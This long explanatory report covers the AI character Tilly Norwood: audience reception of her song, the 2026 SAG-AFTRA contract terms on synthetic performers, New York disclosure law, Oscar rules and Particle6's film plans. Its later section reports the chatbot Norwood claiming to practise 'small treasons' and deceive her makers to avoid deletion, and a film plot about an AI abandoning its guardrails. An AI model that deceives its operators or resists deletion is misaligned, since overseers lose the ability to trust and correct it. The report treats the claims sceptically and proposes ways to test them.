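Edelblum and Poe's result offers a possible explanation. If people hesitate to endorse even AI music they enjoy, they will hesitate more when the song promotes AI, because sharing it looks like agreeing with its message. A song about AI also reminds listeners of their objections. Many participants in Stammer and colleagues' experiment commented on lost work or unlicensed training data rather than on the sound, and one wrote that AI music "undermines and abuses artists".

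However, "Take the Lead" differs from the successful songs in many other ways. The Velvet Sundown built its audience before listeners knew about the AI, while Norwood had already been notorious for six months. The other acts offered soft rock, country and R&B to people who like those styles, while Norwood sang a show tune to an industry that was angry with her. Her song also came with a video in which viewers could see her teeth change, which someone only listening to a song would not notice. A real poet writes the words to Monet's songs. Many reviewers also thought Norwood's song was bad.

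The song's advocacy probably made the reception worse, since many critics attacked it directly, but these cases cannot show by how much. A fair test would change only the lyrics, to ones about heartbreak, and show each version to people who had never heard of Norwood.

### Better tools since March 2026

Suno switched to its v6 models in September, but we can't judge from that alone how much better the new voices are. Progress in video is even harder to judge from this case because Particle6 never named its video tools. The spring of 2026 is also an uneven starting point for measuring progress, because software could then produce a convincing fist fight but not a convincing dance.

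If AI video and music tools improve, conclusions based on their faults become weaker. McNamara's remark about lip-sync describes one video from March. The listening tests are older. Figueiredo and colleagues used Suno songs posted by February 2025, so their listeners might do worse with current ones. The 56 percent who answered "never" did so before Seedance 2.0 came out, and some may have changed their minds since.

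Better software alone would not make people more willing to endorse AI music or give an AI character a life offscreen. That should help human stars keep their careers, but extras and stunt doubles have little protection because their AI replacements only have to look right for a few seconds.

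## The actors' contract of 2026 and the proposed "Tilly Tax"

Extras and stunt doubles can't count on audiences to object to their replacement, so they depend more on what their union can negotiate. When "Take the Lead" came out, their union, SAG-AFTRA, was negotiating a new contract with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the Hollywood studios. The talks began on 9 February 2026, broke off on 15 March, resumed on 27 April and ended in a tentative deal on 2 May, according to the AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026).

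The actors' negotiations paused five days after the video's release so that the studios could begin scheduled talks with the Writers Guild. There is no evidence that the song affected the actors' negotiations. The union's best-known idea about synthetic performers also predated the song. Slashdot's *Unable To Stop AI, SAG-AFTRA Mulls a Studio Tax On Digital Performers* (2026) quotes a January Variety report that mentioned a royalty studios might pay into a union fund when they used synthetic actors in place of humans. People called it the "Tilly Tax", after Norwood.

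### How the tax would have worked

Accounts of the amount varied. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, people expected the union to ask for as much as the production would have paid a member to play the role. Swezey (2026) described the tax as a fee that would make synthetic performers cost as much as real actors. *Actors union is bargaining for ‘Tilly tax’ on AI film characters*, Swezey's article, also quoted Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's executive director and chief negotiator, who explained the purpose at a labour movement summit in late March, saying, "We've got to make sure the economic incentives drive work for humans."

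That is true of wages but not of everything else. Suppose a supporting character appears alone in several scenes at a castle, and the producer can either film an actor there or generate the scenes with AI. The figures in this example are invented.

| Cost | Human actor | Synthetic performer, no tax | Synthetic performer, with tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor's pay | $40,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Payment to the union fund | $0 | $0 | $40,000 |
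| Travel and hotel | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Castle and set | $30,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Extra shooting days | $20,000 | $0 | $0 |
| AI tools and staff | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |

Without the tax, the producer saves $80,000 by using AI. The tax cancels the $40,000 saved on wages, but the producer still saves the other $40,000 on the set, travel and shooting days.

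The result changes if the character shares every scene with human actors, because the production then needs the castle and the shooting days anyway. Casting a human in the role costs an extra $50,000 in pay and travel. The synthetic performer costs $20,000 without the tax and $60,000 with it, so the tax makes the human the cheaper choice.

The tax would therefore have protected actors best in conventional films and least in films made entirely with AI, which is where Van der Velden had said in November that she wanted to keep Norwood. The tax would also not have covered AI-generated animals and establishing shots, since no performer appears in them.

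### Why the studios refused

Two studio sources told TheWrap that the payment was a nonstarter because synthetic performers were still hypothetical for the studios. The studios have always been reluctant to agree to contract terms for a technology before there is an established way to use it, and this reluctance contributed to the deadlock over AI that led to the 2023 strike.

This explanation is a little odd, since a tax on something the studios do not use would have cost them nothing at first. They may not have wanted to set a price before knowing how useful synthetic performers would be. A payment equal to an actor's full wage would also have removed one of the main reasons to try them.

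### What the studios agreed to instead

The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the AI terms. The previous contract already required producers to notify the union and bargain if they wanted to use a synthetic performer, as SAG-AFTRA reminded them in its 2025 statement on Norwood. The new contract keeps that requirement and sets a strict schedule for it.

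Producers also accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and agree that humans will continue to do the work the contract covers. They state that they "do not intend" to use a synthetic performer in a human role that a human would otherwise play, unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. If a producer breaks any of these commitments, the union can take the case to an outside arbitrator and ask for more in damages than a human would have earned in the role.

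The contract now calls such a character a "Synthetic" instead of a "Synthetic Performer", in keeping with the union's view that Norwood is not an actor. A character still doesn't count as a Synthetic if it has a human voice or a recognizable person's likeness, or if the producer has hired a human for the role.

Norwood may not always meet this definition, now that van der Velden supplies her movements. If a studio hired van der Velden to play a role through Norwood, it would have hired a human, and the rules on synthetic performers might not apply. This is reasonable as long as the human does most of the acting. But a producer might avoid the rules by hiring someone only to read the lines, and that job would be a poor substitute for an on-screen role.

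### How enforceable the wording is

"Do not intend" sounds weaker than "will not", because a producer might honestly have had no such intention in May 2026 and form one in 2028. But the union's right to arbitration covers this declaration too, so the two sides presumably meant it as more than a statement of their plans.

According to TheWrap's sources, the contract doesn't define the vaguer phrase, "significant additional value", so it is unclear whether saving money counts. The value has to be "to the motion picture", which suggests that the film must get better and not just cheaper. A producer could answer that the money saved on one role paid for better scenes elsewhere, much as van der Velden argues that AI can rescue underfunded films. An arbitrator would have to decide whether that meets the requirement.

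The comparison with digital replicas makes the test much stricter. A producer must show that the synthetic performer adds significant value over both a real actor in person and a digital replica of one. A synthetic performer can do a dangerous stunt safely, for example, but so can a replica, and the actor behind the replica has a right to consent and payment. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that there was "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities". If he is right, a producer will rarely have a good argument for using a synthetic performer, provided that cost doesn't count.

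He did say that a producer might have a good argument in one case, when the character is synthetic. Norwood would suit such a part, since her makers openly present her as an AI.

Crabtree-Ireland expects bargaining and any arbitration to take about a month in all, which a producer would have to allow for when booking actors and stages. That is a nuisance for a television series on a tight schedule, but not much of an obstacle for a film that takes two years to make.

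He also argued that the vagueness helps the union, because a company that uses a synthetic performer risks losing in arbitration. "That uncertainty is itself a deterrent," he said. This is plausible, but a possible penalty deters less than a certain one of the same size. In the castle example, the tax would have cost the producer $40,000 every time. A producer who expects to win half of such cases would have to face damages of $80,000 to be equally deterred, ignoring legal fees and delay. The contract allows an award that large but does not guarantee it. The union also faces a risk, since losing an early case would encourage other producers to use synthetic performers.

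In AFP's *Hollywood studios and actors' union find common ground on AI* (2026), union leader Crabtree-Ireland called the terms "a very strong disincentive" but not quite a complete prohibition. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that the terms would let the two sides discuss real projects as AI develops and lay the groundwork for something more concrete in the next contract. The meaning of "significant additional value" depends largely on cases that have yet to arise.

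### Digital twins and training data

The agreement also affects van der Velden's advice to actors to create digital twins of themselves. If a producer wanted to use a digital replica that an actor had made, the previous contract required the actor's consent but left the fee to negotiation. The new one sets the union's minimum day rate as the lowest fee. The actor also receives residuals, the payments for reruns and other later uses, if an actor appearing in person would have received them. This makes her proposal somewhat safer for unknown actors, but it doesn't create demand for their twins.

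Producers may not use an actor's replica during a strike if they would need the actor's consent and the actor could have refused to work. The talent agents' summary lists no similar rule for synthetic performers, although they would be at least as useful to a studio during a strike.

The union won much less on training data. If a producer is paid for licensing its films to an unaffiliated company to train a commercial AI system that the public can use, the producer must notify the union and, if asked, meet to discuss the licence. The discussion can include payment to performers, but the producer doesn't have to agree to any. The term also doesn't address training on films without a licence, which was the union's main complaint about how Norwood was created.

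### The vote and the critics

The union's national board approved the deal with 89 percent in favour, and members voted on it from 14 May to 4 June. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reported that 91.42 percent of voters were in favour, on a turnout of 19.25 percent. That means about 18 percent of eligible members voted yes and fewer than 2 percent voted no. The contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030.

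The result is weak evidence of what actors think of the AI terms, because they voted on a package that also included pay rises of 3 percent a year and a plan to merge the union's two pension funds. Most members did not vote, perhaps because they were content or because the outcome seemed certain.

Some people in the union wanted tighter restrictions and warned that the studios would face little constraint, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*, a copy of Variety's report. RedShark News' *No more strikes?* (2026) describes these critics' view that the "significant additional value" test is too vague to hold. Welk (2026) noted in *SAG-AFTRA's AI Deal Closes Key Loopholes in Hollywood Actor Protections* that some actors considered anything short of an outright ban a failure. In TheWrap's view, no union could have negotiated one.

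Critics also objected to the length of the contract, which runs for four years instead of the usual three. The union cannot strike over synthetic performers until 2030, and AI tools will change many times before then. The studios proposed the fourth year, and the union agreed only after the studios "made it worthwhile to members", according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026).

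The harshest criticism came from outside the union. *Vote NO on the SAG-AFTRA tentative agreement* (2026), published by the socialist website WSWS, called the deal a sellout that gave the studios labour peace in the very years when AI was likely to replace the most actors. It also objected that companies can still bargain with actors individually over digital replicas and press them to sign away their rights to get work. The site opposes the union's leadership on principle, but this objection is serious. By its figures, fewer than 12 percent of members earn more than $26,470 a year, and the rest find it hard to turn down a job.

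### Whether the contract reaches Particle6

The contract binds the producers who have signed it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) describes the AMPTP as negotiating for a coalition of major Hollywood studios, streamers and production companies. Nothing suggests that Particle6, a small London company, has signed. It could therefore make a film in Britain with Norwood in the lead without notifying SAG-AFTRA or showing that she adds significant value.

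The contract can still affect the company through its customers. A Hollywood studio that wanted to use Norwood in a production would have to notify SAG-AFTRA and bargain, and the union could take the studio to arbitration. This makes her less attractive to the biggest potential clients. The union also forbids its members to work for producers who have not signed its contracts, so a film that paired Norwood with American stars would normally have to follow the union's rules.

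It is less clear whether the commitments would apply if a studio bought a finished film from a company outside the contract. They concern what producers do, and the studio would not have produced the film.

### Advertising law and the Oscars

A New York law on synthetic performers applies to companies whether or not they have signed an agreement with the union. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 11 December 2025, and it took effect on 9 June 2026. Advertisers who know that an advertisement contains a synthetic performer must disclose this conspicuously. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, which is very little for a large advertiser.

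In *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'*, Huamani (2026) reported that SAG-AFTRA was the law's biggest supporter and that advertising associations strongly opposed it. The law exempts audio advertisements, advertisements that use AI only for translation, and advertisements for films, television programmes and video games that themselves feature the synthetic performer.

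According to Crowell & Moring's *Synthetic Performers, Real Consequences* (2026), New York's law covers any advertisement that reaches consumers in the state, wherever the advertiser is based, so a London company is not exempt. A shampoo advertisement featuring Norwood would need a label there, but a trailer for a film starring her would not. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties* noted that New York was the only state with such a law that summer, though California was considering a similar bill.

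The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences announced its own rule on 1 May 2026, the day before the union's tentative deal. Under its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026), an acting role is eligible only if it appears in the film's legal billing and is "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent". The rule applies to films released in cinemas in 2026, which compete at the 2027 ceremony. Screenplays must be "human-authored", so a script written by ChatGPT, like the one for Norwood's first sketch, could not win a writing award.

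NPR's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* (2026) called the change a blow for Norwood, whose Instagram caption seven weeks earlier was about looking forward to the Oscars. Van der Velden might have a better chance than her character if she played a role through performance capture and the film credited her. She could then argue that a human had performed the role, and the Academy could ask for details of how the film used AI.

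The rule does not disqualify a whole film for featuring Norwood. PetaPixel's *The Oscar Must Go to a Human for Performances and Writing* (2026) reports that, outside the acting and writing awards, using AI tools will "neither help nor harm" a film's chances of a nomination, though voters will consider how far humans were responsible for the creative work.

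## What followed the video, April to December 2026

The Academy's rule did not immediately affect Norwood, who had no feature film to enter. Particle6 had presented "Take the Lead" as a preview of her acting debut and the Tillyverse, both due in 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Tilly Norwood creator accelerates AI-first entertainment push*, Xicoia planned on-screen appearances and direct interaction with fans by 2026, and was hiring for nine roles, including a junior comedy writer and an "AI wizard-in-chief".

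By early December, fans could talk to Norwood. Whether she had made her acting debut depends on what counts as one.

### "Audition Tape" and "Architectrix"

In late September, Particle6 listed three films on the character's website. It dated "Audition Tape" 2026 and described the short "Architectrix" and the feature "Misaligned" as in development. That leaves "Audition Tape" as the only candidate for the promised debut.

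The company said in July that Norwood had spent months acting in "a collection of AI test scenes", and "Audition Tape" may well consist of some of them. If so, it is a modest debut, since human actors don't normally list audition tapes among their films.

There is no sign that the Tillyverse opened. When Xicoia hired Mark Whelan, a former Amazon Prime Video executive, to run strategy and operations, it described the Tillyverse as a constantly evolving digital universe in which AI characters would "live, collaborate and build careers". Televisual's *Tilly Norwood AI talent studio hires head of strategy* reported that the Tillyverse would launch later that year. The September website mentioned it only in Norwood's postal address, followed by "The Cloud". The Tillyverse is also the setting of the film "Misaligned", so audiences may first see it there.

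### "Misaligned"

Particle6 announced "Misaligned" on 6 July and said that Norwood would "take the lead", repeating the title of the music video. IBM pointed out that the name "Misaligned" refers to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

The film is a comedy-drama about growing up. Its heroine, Tilly, is an AI who has no body, childhood or experiences of her own, but has access to everyone else's experiences. A seductive rogue bot from the dark web persuades her to abandon the guardrails that restrict what she may do. She develops desires and ambitions, and becomes more famous as she becomes more human. According to Televisual's *Particle6 announces feature starring AI character*, she also starts to feel shame that "her being has been built on the whole of humanity".

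That last turn is close to SAG-AFTRA's complaint about training data. It is a more promising answer to critics than the song was, because a comedy can let its heroine be in the wrong. Payment would presumably still matter more than a fictional character's shame to the performers whose work trained the tools.

Particle6 calls the production a hybrid. According to TVBEurope's *Particle6 plans first full-length artificial intelligence feature film*, directors, writers and editors are to work alongside AI specialists, and the company plans to train film professionals in AI during the production. Particle6 said it had already retrained its own team of more than 30 film-makers, actors, creatives and technologists.

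The test scenes were meant to show whether current tools could produce emotionally engaging drama and whether Norwood could carry a story. Van der Velden concluded that AI can support high-end narrative film, "but only with substantial amounts of human craft, skill, judgement and time". Her company set the test and judged the results, so audiences may disagree. Her conclusion fits poorly with the earlier claim of a 90 percent saving.

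The press release named no director, writer, human actor, financier, distributor or release date. ABC News' *AI-generated 'actress' Tilly Norwood making feature film debut in 'Misaligned'* (2026) reported that the film had key collaborators attached, but in Televisual's fuller version of the announcement they were "currently being attached", which means the company was still looking for some of them.

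Van der Velden told Reuters that Particle6 was working with "very well-known Hollywood directors, writers, actors" and was keeping their names private because of the likely backlash, as CP24 reported. The secrecy is understandable, given how actors had threatened to treat any agency that signed Norwood. But outsiders cannot check her claim, as with the unnamed agencies of 2025. She also said that these people were learning to use AI, which does not mean that they had joined the film.

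She hoped to finish "Misaligned" within 12 months, or by about July 2027, so the film was not yet overdue in December 2026. The schedule is ambitious, though. Reuters reported that the company's tools could generate at most 30 seconds of video at a time, but most shots in a modern film last only a few seconds. The number of shots is a bigger problem. A 90-minute film with an average shot of five seconds needs 1,080 of them, all with the same face. If the team kept about one clip in 20, as the makers of the 2025 advertisement did, it would have to generate more than 21,000. Newer tools should waste fewer clips, but a drama needs much better acting than a shot of a woman on an inflatable flamingo.

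### "Storm Dogs"

The company's other feature is "Storm Dogs", a family adventure about five dogs, a toddler and a massive storm. On 25 September, *Tilly Norwood Creators Team With 'Lion King' Director Rob Minkoff* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the company had partnered on the film with Minkoff, who co-directed *The Lion King* and directed *Stuart Little*.

"Team with" was a slight overstatement. GeekTyrant's *STORM DOGS Film Project Teams THE LION KING Director Rob Minkoff* used similar wording in its headline, but reported that Minkoff was "in advanced discussions" to develop and executive produce the film. By 1 December the trade press described him as attached to develop it. No one has announced that he has agreed to direct it.

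The pitch has no obvious part for Norwood. Van der Velden told The Ankler in 2025 that AI could supply the animals in a conventional film, and a film about dogs in a storm is a sensible place to try this. Using AI for the dogs would also be easier to defend to actors than using a synthetic leading lady, because it would take few roles from them.

### The claim that Norwood creates jobs

Van der Velden spent much of July defending the character against the charge that it would put actors out of work. According to CBS News' *Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs*, she said Norwood had allowed her to hire more staff. As evidence, she said her small team had grown sixfold since she turned to AI and that the new employees included actors.

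If the team of "30+" was six times its former size, it had started with about five people. Yet about 15 people had worked on the character in 2025, and 18 on the music video, many of them presumably freelancers. If some of them later joined the staff, the staff grew faster than the amount of work, and the sixfold figure overstates how many people owe their work to Norwood.

Accounts also differ on how long the growth took. In July, Reuters reported that the workforce had grown sixfold in six months. In December, van der Velden said it had grown sixfold "in just over a year" (Creamer, 2026, *Tilly Norwood studio adds Head of Character, Scripted Producer*). Both can be true if nearly all the hiring took place in the first half of 2026, or she may have been using a round number loosely.

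Particle6 has been hiring, and some of the jobs suit people from traditional film and television. Laura Hafes, its first scripted producer, had worked on *The Crown*. Jeremiah Krage, who played Tinky Winky in *Teletubbies*, became its head of character. In December the company was also looking for creative producers, AI film-makers and account managers.

It is harder to say how many of these jobs exist because of Norwood, because Particle6 also makes advertisements and does production work for other companies. In July it called its advertising division "rapidly scaling". Norwood's fame has probably brought in some of these clients. The CBS News headline placed the jobs in Hollywood, but 25 or so new jobs at a London company are not evidence about Hollywood employment.

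Van der Velden told Reuters, "Just because photography is here, doesn't mean we don't paint anymore." Painting did survive as an art, but photography took away most of the work of painters who made miniature portraits for a living. An actor who needs to earn a living is more like those painters than like painting as an art.

### The magazine profile

On 31 May, before any of these announcements, The New York Times Magazine published a profile of Norwood by Taffy Brodesser-Akner. Sarah, a columnist at the gossip site LaineyGossip, considers Brodesser-Akner one of the best celebrity profilers working, at a time when celebrities often avoid profiles. She thought Brodesser-Akner sounded "completely defeated" by the end of the interview.

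An AI character has no reason to avoid being profiled, but a profiler has little to find. A good profile usually depends on things the subject didn't mean to reveal, and a character whose makers wrote her personality has no private life. The most interesting part of Sarah's account is about Van der Velden and the acting career she gave up, perhaps because Van der Velden does have a private life.

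### The talking version

In the autumn, Particle6 launched what it called a fully interactive version of Norwood. The public can chat with her through her website. Krage, a consultant on this version, helped van der Velden develop the character's personality, conversational style and tone of voice. He said that good AI characters need "more performance skill, not less".

At a press conference in September, Norwood answered questions in several languages but would not improvise. She switched to Cantonese during an interview with the British broadcaster Piers Morgan. She also returned to Zurich, where the controversy had begun.

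The company defined much of this version of Norwood in a single document. In an interview for Fortune, *AI actress Tilly Norwood hints that she can tell lies*, Edwards (2026) described her as a 15-page prompt that van der Velden had perfected after thousands of tries. A prompt is a set of written instructions for a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Van der Velden said that Norwood works equally well on any of the major models, so her company did not have to build its own.

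The rest of the system is probably conventional. Speech recognition software turns a visitor's question into text. Another program combines the prompt, the conversation so far and the new question into one text and sends it to the model, along with any camera images. The model generates a reply word by word, based on all of this input. A synthetic voice reads the reply aloud while other software moves the lips of a generated face. Some newer models process sound directly and need fewer steps.

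This makes the Cantonese less surprising. The major language models have learned dozens of languages from their training data, so a character that runs on one can use them without any teaching from Particle6. The refusal to improvise doesn't show that the software couldn't do it. Language models make up scenes readily, so the refusal may have come from an instruction in the prompt, or the model may simply have produced a reply that suited the character.

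Edwards met Norwood in November at Web Summit in Lisbon, through the camera on van der Velden's laptop. Norwood mentioned his pink shirt and suit and asked whether they were at Web Summit, apparently because she had recognized the logo behind him. Van der Velden confirmed that nobody had told Norwood where they were.

Other replies were nonsense. Norwood told Edwards that she could do "a very good read of a person in their grave". When he asked over a glitchy internet connection whether she could see them, she answered "Loud and clear!" People usually say this when asked about a connection, and a language model can produce it whether or not the connection is good.

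A year earlier, at the same conference, van der Velden had agreed that Norwood would be able to think and act on her own within a year. The talking version does hold unscripted conversations, so the prediction was not completely wrong. But any thinking comes from someone else's model, which van der Velden prompted to play Norwood. In March, van der Velden had said that she would supply Norwood's movements and expressions in films herself, so the same name and face are now used for both a chatbot and a digital character performed by a human.

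### What her answers about herself are worth

In the Fortune interview, Edwards asked Norwood whether she worried about being deleted. She replied that she was "far too funny" for anyone to delete her. When Edwards asked how she would avoid it, she said she had already started by "practicing some very small treasons", such as giving unapproved answers that her makers mistook for a bug. She added that deceiving the people she worked with was probably not allowed, but that she thought of it as "a more creative interpretation of the truth".

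Fortune's headline said that Norwood "might have the ability to avoid being deleted", but the interview gives very little reason to think so. Van der Velden told Edwards that a fondness for small deceptions was "written into her prompt as part of her character". A model told to play a cheeky young woman who likes little lies will tend to give cheeky answers about lying, whether or not it has ever deceived anyone.

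The answers also describe events that the model may have no record of. A language model has access to earlier conversations only if its operator stores them and supplies them again. If Particle6 does not do this, the small treasons must be made up. Even if it does, the software could not avoid deletion through speech alone. The prompt is a document on somebody's computer, and protecting it would require the ability to copy files or change settings, which a chatbot that can only produce speech does not have.

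Particle6 could better find out what the system can do by checking which files and programs it can reach, and by comparing records of past conversations with the answers it was supposed to give. It could also delete the lines about small lies from the prompt and ask Edwards's questions again, many times and on several models. If the talk of treason disappeared, the prompt was the cause, but if it continued, the models themselves would need examining.

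Norwood's reassuring answers warrant the same suspicion. She told Edwards that she refuses roles that would replace real actors, but her company chooses her roles and has an obvious interest in her saying this. Van der Velden can read the prompt and the records, so her assurance that Norwood "holds to her guardrails very well" is better evidence, though she is also selling the character. Norwood's answer about the Web Summit logo is stronger evidence than either statement, because Edwards could see for himself that it was right.

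The betrayals were good publicity for "Misaligned", a film about a heroine who abandons her guardrails. Norwood mentioned the film in the same interview, and the article's picture of her came from a file named "Tilly Dark Side".

### From film star to "awareness project"

In 2025 van der Velden had said she wanted Norwood to be the next Scarlett Johansson. When ABC News asked her about that remark in December 2025, she said it was "absolutely not my plan". In the press release for "Misaligned", she said the ambition had "always been to show the creative industry what is possible with AI". Later in July she told Reuters that "Tilly was made to be a talking point".

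In September the company went further on the website, saying in the character's voice that it had made her because the people building AI and the people making films "had stopped speaking the same language". Nobody would have read another report about this, it said, so van der Velden made an actress. It presented the hostility as a success because people were "still talking about AI".

Awareness projects do not usually look for talent agents, and there is no evidence that van der Velden described Norwood as an awareness project when she was looking for an agent. Her aims may have been mixed from the start, or she may simply have changed her mind. But hardly any reaction could count against her new account, which was also true of her defence of the song in March.

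The website's four subjects are consent, likeness, credit and disclosure, and actors' unions have also called for rules on most of them. The website includes a call for countries to work together on these subjects, but no specific rules. Van der Velden's position on consent is weaker than the union's. She told Reuters that she had limited knowledge of what the tools had been trained on, and that people have to "accept that it's been trained on all of us". The important thing to her was a strong policy from now on.

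The new purpose has not replaced the old one. Norwood is still due to star in a feature film, and in September van der Velden was still talking about the "enormous number of offers" Norwood had received in the past year, according to Nieuws.nl's *AI-actrice Tilly Norwood krijgt 'veel aanbiedingen'* (2026). Van der Velden was still keeping Norwood out of traditional films. The website sells Tilly and anti-Tilly T-shirts for £15 each. In late September, the anti-Tilly bucket hat was available for £20 and the Tilly one was out of stock.

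Particle6 sells AI production, so making people aware of what AI can do also advertises its business. By December, Krage was developing new AI characters for Particle6 and for its entertainment and advertising clients. At the Content London conference that week, van der Velden said the company planned to raise new capital in 2027 and was considering buying other companies, as C21Media's *Tilly Norwood prodco Particle6 plans to raise capital, eyes acquisitions* (2026) reported.
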